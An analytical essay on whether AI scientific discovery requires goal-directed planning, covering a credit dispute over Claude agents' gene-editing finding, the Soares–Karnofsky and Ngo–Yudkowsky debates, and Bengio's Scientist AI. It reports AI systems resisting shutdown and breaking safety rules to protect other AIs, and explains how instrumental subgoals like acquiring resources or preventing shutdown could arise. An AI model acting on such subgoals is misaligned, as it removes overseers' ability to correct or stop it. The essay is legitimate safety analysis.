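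NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. According to the article, Anthropic accepts that earlier research had identified the underlying enzyme, and it says it only recognized the pattern beside it. Mestre says his group had found that pattern more than a year before.

The resemblance between the two findings can't settle the matter, because two competent groups searching the same databases should find the same pattern if it is really in the DNA. Mestre was struck that Claude had also used data from the same 2022 experiment as his group. But that experiment had recorded the RNA that jumbo phages, the viruses in question, produce during an infection, so anyone who wanted to know whether the viruses used the pattern would have had a reason to look there. Mestre acknowledges that it could be a coincidence.

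Even if Anthropic's denial is correct, Claude could have picked up a hint from a public source, such as the patent filing, if it described enough of the system. The scientists also gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, and Anthropic has not published the exact prompts. Without those prompts and a full record of what the agents did, outsiders can't tell how far the instructions narrowed the search.

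Researchers could test this by repeating the search with a model trained before Mestre shared anything with Claude. If that model found the pattern, his unpublished work was not necessary, but if it failed, the reason might be that older models are weaker. Researchers could also ask the current model about the enzymes without giving it the databases. An accurate description of the repeats would suggest that it had learned about them beforehand, although failure to describe them wouldn't rule out a subtler influence.

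If the agents found the pattern independently, the result is good evidence of what they can do, even if the Copenhagen group found it first. Duede and Friedman's definition of discovery leaves open who deserves credit, because the gap in knowledge had closed for a few specialists but not for people who relied on published papers. In either case, the agents' contribution was limited. People chose the family of enzymes, supplied the examples and did the laboratory work, and nobody yet knows what the system does for the virus.

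## Whether discovery requires planning towards outcomes

Claude's agents searched for reverse transcriptases because people had told them to. Human scientists often decide for themselves what to look for, work out which steps might lead there, and change course when a step fails. This involves consequentialist planning, which means choosing actions that they predict will lead to a goal.

Whether an artificial scientist has to plan like this matters for AI risk, because plans for very different goals tend to share certain steps. Suppose a system can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and bring about any of nine others. If its goal is equally likely to be any of the ten outcomes, staying on is the better choice nine times out of ten. Gaining money, computing power and knowledge also helps with most goals. AI researchers call these shared steps convergent instrumental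 subgoals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that pursuing them could bring a capable AI agent into conflict with people, even if it had no malice and its original goal seemed harmless.

Developers don't choose goals at random, so the nine-in-ten figure isn't a forecast. A system whose main goal was to obey its operators would let them switch it off. But Bengio and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals in a way that rules out unwanted behaviour.

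*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of AI systems resisting shutdown when they had not finished a task. Planning may not be the only cause of such behaviour. *AI Safety* (2026) mentions AI systems that broke safety rules to protect other AI systems, which was risky for them and did not seem to help with the user's goal. It suggests that they may have learned this by imitating human writing. Different training data might remove a danger that comes from imitation, but the danger from planning will be harder to avoid if discovery requires it.

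### Soares's argument

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies AI risk, thinks that a system can't learn to do original research without picking up these subgoals. He discussed this in late 2022 with Holden Karnofsky, who was writing a series of essays on AI risk. Karnofsky's summary, *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), is about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, but the argument applies to any research that goes well beyond known examples.

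The two men considered a training method that Karnofsky had chosen because it seemed relatively safe. Developers would train a language model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3 to predict text until it could do the work of a top alignment researcher. They would then use about ten rounds of further training to make it act exactly like one researcher, called Alice. Both men agreed that a perfect imitation of a decent person would be safe.

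Soares expects the imitation to go wrong in roughly this way:

1. The model first learns superficial facts about Alice, such as that when she finishes examining one neuron in a network, she examines another.
2. At some point Alice has examined all the neurons and has to decide what to do next. No earlier example shows the model what she will do.
3. To predict her, the model has to learn what people do in such situations. They ask what they are trying to achieve and why, look for obstacles and remove them, and gain knowledge that will be useful whatever they do next. A model without these habits will do something that only looks like research, such as examining the first neuron again.
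4. The habits work for almost any goal, so the model can use them for goals that Alice doesn't have. It may even acquire new goals by asking what it is really trying to do.

Soares thinks the model wouldn't learn Alice's decency along with her habits because decency is harder to learn from examples. People remove obstacles all the time, but the examples will rarely, if ever, show Alice turning down a chance to take over the world. Her everyday good behaviour isn't very informative either, because even a ruthless Alice would usually have selfish reasons not to murder people for their money. The model can therefore predict what she does without learning what she values. Errors in the habits also tend to get corrected, since a system that pursues its goals badly can detect its lack of progress, but nothing similar corrects a mistaken idea of what Alice would refuse to do.

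Soares was about 85% confident in this argument, which rests on reasoning about how training might go, not on an experiment. The example also assumes part of what it needs to show. Training a model to predict Alice encourages it to learn planning because Alice plans, but training it on protein structures or collider data does so only if planning is the only way to solve the problems it faces. Soares believes planning is the only way to do research that goes far enough beyond what is known, but an example about imitating a human researcher can't establish this.

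### Karnofsky's reply and two tests

Karnofsky thinks Soares could be right but is much less confident. He doesn't picture creative intellectual work as involving so much reflection on goals. He can imagine a system that is "dumb in many ways" and still does excellent alignment research. He also suspects that a realistic amount of training could teach a system to avoid obviously terrible actions, which is much less demanding than sharing all of Alice's values.

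A reviewer who later commented on the discussion points out that this hope requires an imitation of the researcher good enough to do the research but not so good that it includes the researcher's ability to pursue goals, and such an imitation may not exist. The reviewer still thinks neither side has a decisive case.

Karnofsky proposed that Soares should change his mind if AI systems trained by roughly the methods of the time did really useful alignment research while still reasoning badly in other areas and showing few signs of reflecting on their goals. As a rough standard for such research, he suggested that an AI should be the main contributor to a paper about as impressive as the weaker ones on a list of good alignment papers. Karnofsky would reconsider his own view if AI systems were often lead authors of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature*, yet produced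 no alignment research of this kind.

Soares welcomed the attempt to be explicit but was less hopeful that it would produce a clear result. He thinks a lot of well-regarded alignment work is hopeless, so the two might disagree about whether a given paper counts.

The research agents from summer 2026 don't clearly pass either test. Karnofsky wanted signs that a system could push beyond the research frontier. Chen and colleagues' agents found better ways to reduce misbehaviour in language models than experienced researchers did, but people had defined each problem and written its score. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had more freedom, but they tended to answer criticism with caveats, which resembles Soares's description of a system that only seems to be doing research. Poor feedback could also explain this habit, and would be easier to fix.

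### Ngo and Yudkowsky on science without agency

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, debated a similar question in 2021. Ngo suggested that AI systems might come to understand the world much better than people do while being much worse at pursuing goals in it. He thought humans were a misleading example because evolution shaped them to survive and compete with one another but did very little to fit them for science, whereas developers can train a network mainly on scientific problems. He imagined a system that did excellent experiments for a few days but lost track of what it was doing after a month, because its training had never required it to work for that long.

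Yudkowsky answered that these abilities are hard to separate. Natural selection favored people who were good at things like making hand axes and outwitting rivals, and the resulting abilities also let humans build nuclear power stations, which they had never been selected to do. He compared a scientist that can't seek power to a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Someone might be able to build such a system, but a learning process that finds a good way to drive red cars will probably have found a way to drive blue ones too.

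They disagreed less about mathematics. Yudkowsky thought that a system might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach by combining a huge number of fairly shallow patterns with an outer program that directed the search. He considered science more dangerous because it involves hypotheses about the real world. Experiments add another difficulty, since a scientist has to search for a setup whose results depend on which hypothesis is true. He placed analyzing data from a particle collider somewhere in between, provided the system had neither built nor run the collider.

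The proofs that language models produced in 2026 therefore do little to settle the argument. They fit Ngo's view that a system can be very good at intellectual work without being equally good at pursuing goals, but Yudkowsky had already allowed that this could happen in mathematics.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue based on a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues that the danger lies in the plans themselves. Suppose someone could list every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely it was to work. The dialogue suggests that most of the plans near the top would involve acquiring resources, and that most ways of doing so would conflict with human values because those values are complicated. Following a plan could then be dangerous even if the system that produced it did nothing except print it. People could inspect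 the plans first, but they might have to reject many of them and might not recognize a harmful one.

A commenter, apparently Ngo, replied that the same argument could be made about beating a chess grandmaster, where it plainly fails. He thought it probably also failed for the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, but was willing to grant that it worked for taking over the galaxy. Anyone who applies the argument to cancer therefore has to explain why that problem is more like taking over the galaxy than like beating a grandmaster. Another commenter guessed that the danger depends mostly on how hard the task is and how closely it is tied to the real world. Someone asked in reply why the line should fall at that level of difficulty and not at tasks half as hard or ten times as hard.

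Ngo's objection seems right, because no real system chooses from a list of all possible plans. A chess program, for example, can choose only chess moves. "Curing cancer" also involves many different tasks. Predicting the shape of a protein involved in a tumour gives a system no more opportunity to acquire resources than chess does, whereas running a clinical trial involves money, staff and patients.

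### Are subgoals or plans a human workaround?

Griffiths argues that people set subgoals, such as finishing one side of a Rubik's cube before starting the next, because their computing power is limited. With enough computation, a system could plan "all the way to the final goal". Griffiths mentions Go experts who found some moves by AI programs alien because they couldn't tell what the moves were for. A program may choose a move because it gives a small advantage many turns later, with no intermediate aim that a person could name.

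Such a program does not need subgoals, but it still plans, and further ahead than a person could. It could also behave as if it had the dangerous subgoals. In the example with ten possible outcomes, a system that compared every course of action would usually stay switched on, even if staying on was never one of its aims. People who inspected its reasoning for that aim might therefore not find it.

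Expert recognition is a better reason to doubt that discovery requires planning. Skilled people often see what to do without much deliberation, and a chess network trained on Stockfish's estimates can play well without searching. However, Bengio and colleagues describe this kind of play as implicit planning. The network plays moves that lead to wins because Stockfish had already compared moves by their likely results. Recognition can therefore replace planning at the moment of choice while still relying on planning that someone or something did earlier.

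It is less clear how far recognition helps with unfamiliar problems. Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest that people should trust recognition only where they have had practice and feedback, which a researcher lacks on a new kind of problem. A new problem can still have familiar parts, as when Planck borrowed Boltzmann's counting method. But Planck also spent years on failed attempts, and recognition alone doesn't explain why he kept trying.

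Soares thinks that when a researcher has nothing specific to go on, the patterns that still apply are very general ones, such as checking what the goal is and finding what stands in the way. If so, recognizing patterns in unfamiliar problems still leads researchers to plan. This sounds plausible as a description of people, but the chess experiments can't confirm it, because they measured how well masters remembered scrambled positions, not how they would approach a game they had never seen.

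### Where the goal lies

Even if discovery requires selecting actions or ideas by their results, the system that proposes the answer doesn't have to do the selecting. The table compares three kinds of system.

| System | Who sets the goal | What compares possible results | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A predictor such as AlphaFold | People | The training process, which compares predictions with known answers | People |
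| A search such as AlphaEvolve | People, who write the evaluator | The evaluator | A fixed program |
| A long-running research agent | People set the main goal, and the agent sets smaller ones | Mostly the agent | Mostly the agent |

AlphaFold's prediction doesn't depend on how anyone will use it. A biologist may use it to design a drug, but curing a disease is the biologist's aim.

AlphaEvolve as a whole optimizes quite hard for a goal, although the language model inside it may only suggest the next change to a program. When the problem is to pack circles into a square, the evaluator adds up the radii, and no arrangement can score higher by affecting anything outside the computer. If the evaluator instead measured something in the world, such as how often other scientists cited a result, the search would keep whatever increased citations, including exaggerated claims, even if no part of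 the system had planned to mislead anyone. Eurisko provides a very small example, a heuristic that got credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

A research agent makes more of the choices itself. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) defines experiment planning as turning a high-level goal into a structured plan that uses resources efficiently. The agent then chooses its tools and carries out the plan by writing code or controlling robots. It may have to decide whether to repeat a failed measurement or abandon the hypothesis.

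Part of an agent's persistence can still come from outside the agent. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) compares a new research system with, among others, a coding agent in two settings. In one, the agent received a single prompt for each task. In the other, it received the same prompt followed by a fixed number of prompts to continue. The agent could have been the same in both settings, but in the second an outer loop kept it working towards the goal. Whoever controls such a loop can stop the work by ending it, but would have less control if the agent could start new copies of itself or write its own prompts to continue.

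Another system in the comparison, AutoDiscovery, proposes and tests hypotheses using Bayesian surprise, which measures how far an observation shifts beliefs. It looks for unexpected results, so nobody has to specify what it should find. A system like this can explore freely without a preference about how the world should turn out.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants to build artificial scientists that keep prediction separate from the pursuit of goals. In a 2025 paper, he and his colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories that could explain the available data and gives each a probability. A second part answers questions by combining the predictions of those theories.

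They divide agency into intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and the pursuit of goals, and argue that an AI system needs all three to be dangerous in the way they fear. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it could act only by giving probabilities, and it would have no goals. They define a goal as a preference for one outcome over another. A weather forecaster who says there is a 30% chance of rain because the evidence supports that figure has no such preference, at least as a forecaster, but one who says 60% so that people will take umbrellas has a goal.

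The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues describes how developers could train such a predictor. The developers would first label the training text to separate what people say from what is true. If a doctor writes that a drug works, the predictor receives as fact only that the doctor wrote it, and has to estimate the probability of the separate statement that the drug works. An ordinary language model learns to continue the doctor's text and may learn to write as if it shared the doctor's aims, whereas the predictor is supposed to treat those aims as one possible explanation of the text. The paper gives requirements for this labelling but no finished method.

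Developers would also train the predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after people use its answers. Suppose a predictor predicts that a research field will fail, funders withdraw their money, and the field fails. Rewarding the predictor for being accurate would then reward it for helping to cause the failure.

A predictor could still have a choice when more than one forecast would come true. For example, if funders act on its forecasts, a field may succeed or fail depending on which outcome the predictor forecasts. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) warns that hidden goals, such as a preference for worlds that are easier to predict, could plausibly influence that choice. The paper proposes that the predictor give a set of answers so that it doesn't have to pick one. The 2025 version of Scientist AI could instead predict what would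 happen if nobody saw the forecast. In the 2026 version, a surrounding program chooses between the possible answers according to rules that people can inspect.

The 2026 paper also offers a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Under its assumptions,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

To define *R*, the researchers group all possible predictors by how well they do on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply such a share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, for example, the probability would be at most one in a million.

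Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be small because serious harm would usually take many wrong answers that fitted together, such as repeatedly underestimating the danger of each step in a plan. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training rewards those answers. Both expectations are reasonable, but the formula can't show that they hold for a real network, and both numbers would be hard to measure. The result also covers only the predictor, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of an agent built around it, so it leaves open whether a complete artificial scientist would be safe.

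### Does choosing experiments bring planning back?

A predictor can't replace a scientist unless someone or something chooses the experiments. Bengio and colleagues argue that choosing them doesn't require an agent either. The predictor could estimate how likely each result would be under each theory, and a simple program could then calculate which experiment on a list should provide the most information.

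Choosing an experiment because of what it will probably reveal is consequentialist planning, with information as the goal. The robot scientist Adam did this when it estimated how many more tests it would need after each possible result. Nobody had reason to fear it, because it could choose only which yeast strains to grow and what to feed them. Planning becomes more dangerous as a system gets more options and looks further ahead.

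Suppose a laboratory has one instrument, which provides one bit of information a week. Getting access to a second instrument would stop all measurements for two weeks, then double the rate.

| Planning period | Keep measuring | Get the second instrument first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| 4 weeks | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| 10 weeks | 10 bits | 16 bits |

Suppose a program's only goal is information, and it has to give up some measurements at first to get another instrument. It will keep measuring if it plans three weeks ahead, but it will try to get the instrument if it plans ten weeks ahead. It would then also have a reason to prevent a shutdown in the second week, because it would have lost two weeks of measurements and gained nothing yet. If the program can get the instrument only by asking the laboratory's director, this is ordinary research management. If it can also send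 emails, spend money or break into a booking system, someone has to make sure that it doesn't get the instrument in a harmful way.

Bengio and colleagues warn that asking Scientist AI for plans of action could bring back the risks of instrumental goals, even without a formal reward. They also worry that a system choosing experiments might tamper with its sources of information. Their proposed safeguards include excluding such tampering from the set of possible experiments, and using another copy of the predictor to estimate the harm a proposal might do, then rejecting the proposal if the estimate is too high. The second safeguard depends on the predictor recognizing harmful proposals, including ones unlike anything in its data.

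The simplest precaution is to restrict the program to short plans and a fixed list of experiments. In the example, this would yield six fewer bits over ten weeks unless the laboratory's staff noticed that a second instrument was worth getting. They might well do so, since thinking about equipment is part of their job. People can do the long-term planning when there are few such decisions and each can wait for a meeting.

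The reviewer of Karnofsky's discussion says that thinking also takes planning. Someone working on a hard problem has to decide which line of thought to follow and for how long, and judge whether the method is any good. The 2026 design has a component that does part of this work by proposing intermediate statements, such as a sketch of a proof, that might help the predictor reach a better estimate. Choosing a sketch because it will probably help is planning on a small scale, but the only options are statements to consider, and a bad choice mainly wastes computing time.

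Yudkowsky's comparison with cars suggests that the skill might not stay confined to this use. He similarly pointed out that anyone could describe the real situation to a system that plans only for imaginary ones, then carry out its plan. Bengio and colleagues accept that people could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, following its answer, and reporting the results. A predictor that understands the world well enough to do excellent science would presumably give good answers. Whether it becomes an agent therefore depends partly on who can use it and what they connect it to.

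Any discoverer with limited time and equipment has to consider likely results when deciding what to try next. But predicting results, choosing experiments, running them and deciding how long to continue can be divided among different systems. In the self-driving laboratories that *From Replacement to Orchestration* (2026) describes, machines design and run the experiments, while people frame the question and decide which results to pursue.

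This division of work becomes harder to maintain as the machines get faster. If a laboratory's robots can start a thousand experiments a day, having a person approve each one will slow them down greatly. People can approve general aims instead, but then the system decides more of how to achieve them. A competitor that also lets its system choose the aims may get results sooner, which gives everyone else a reason to do the same.
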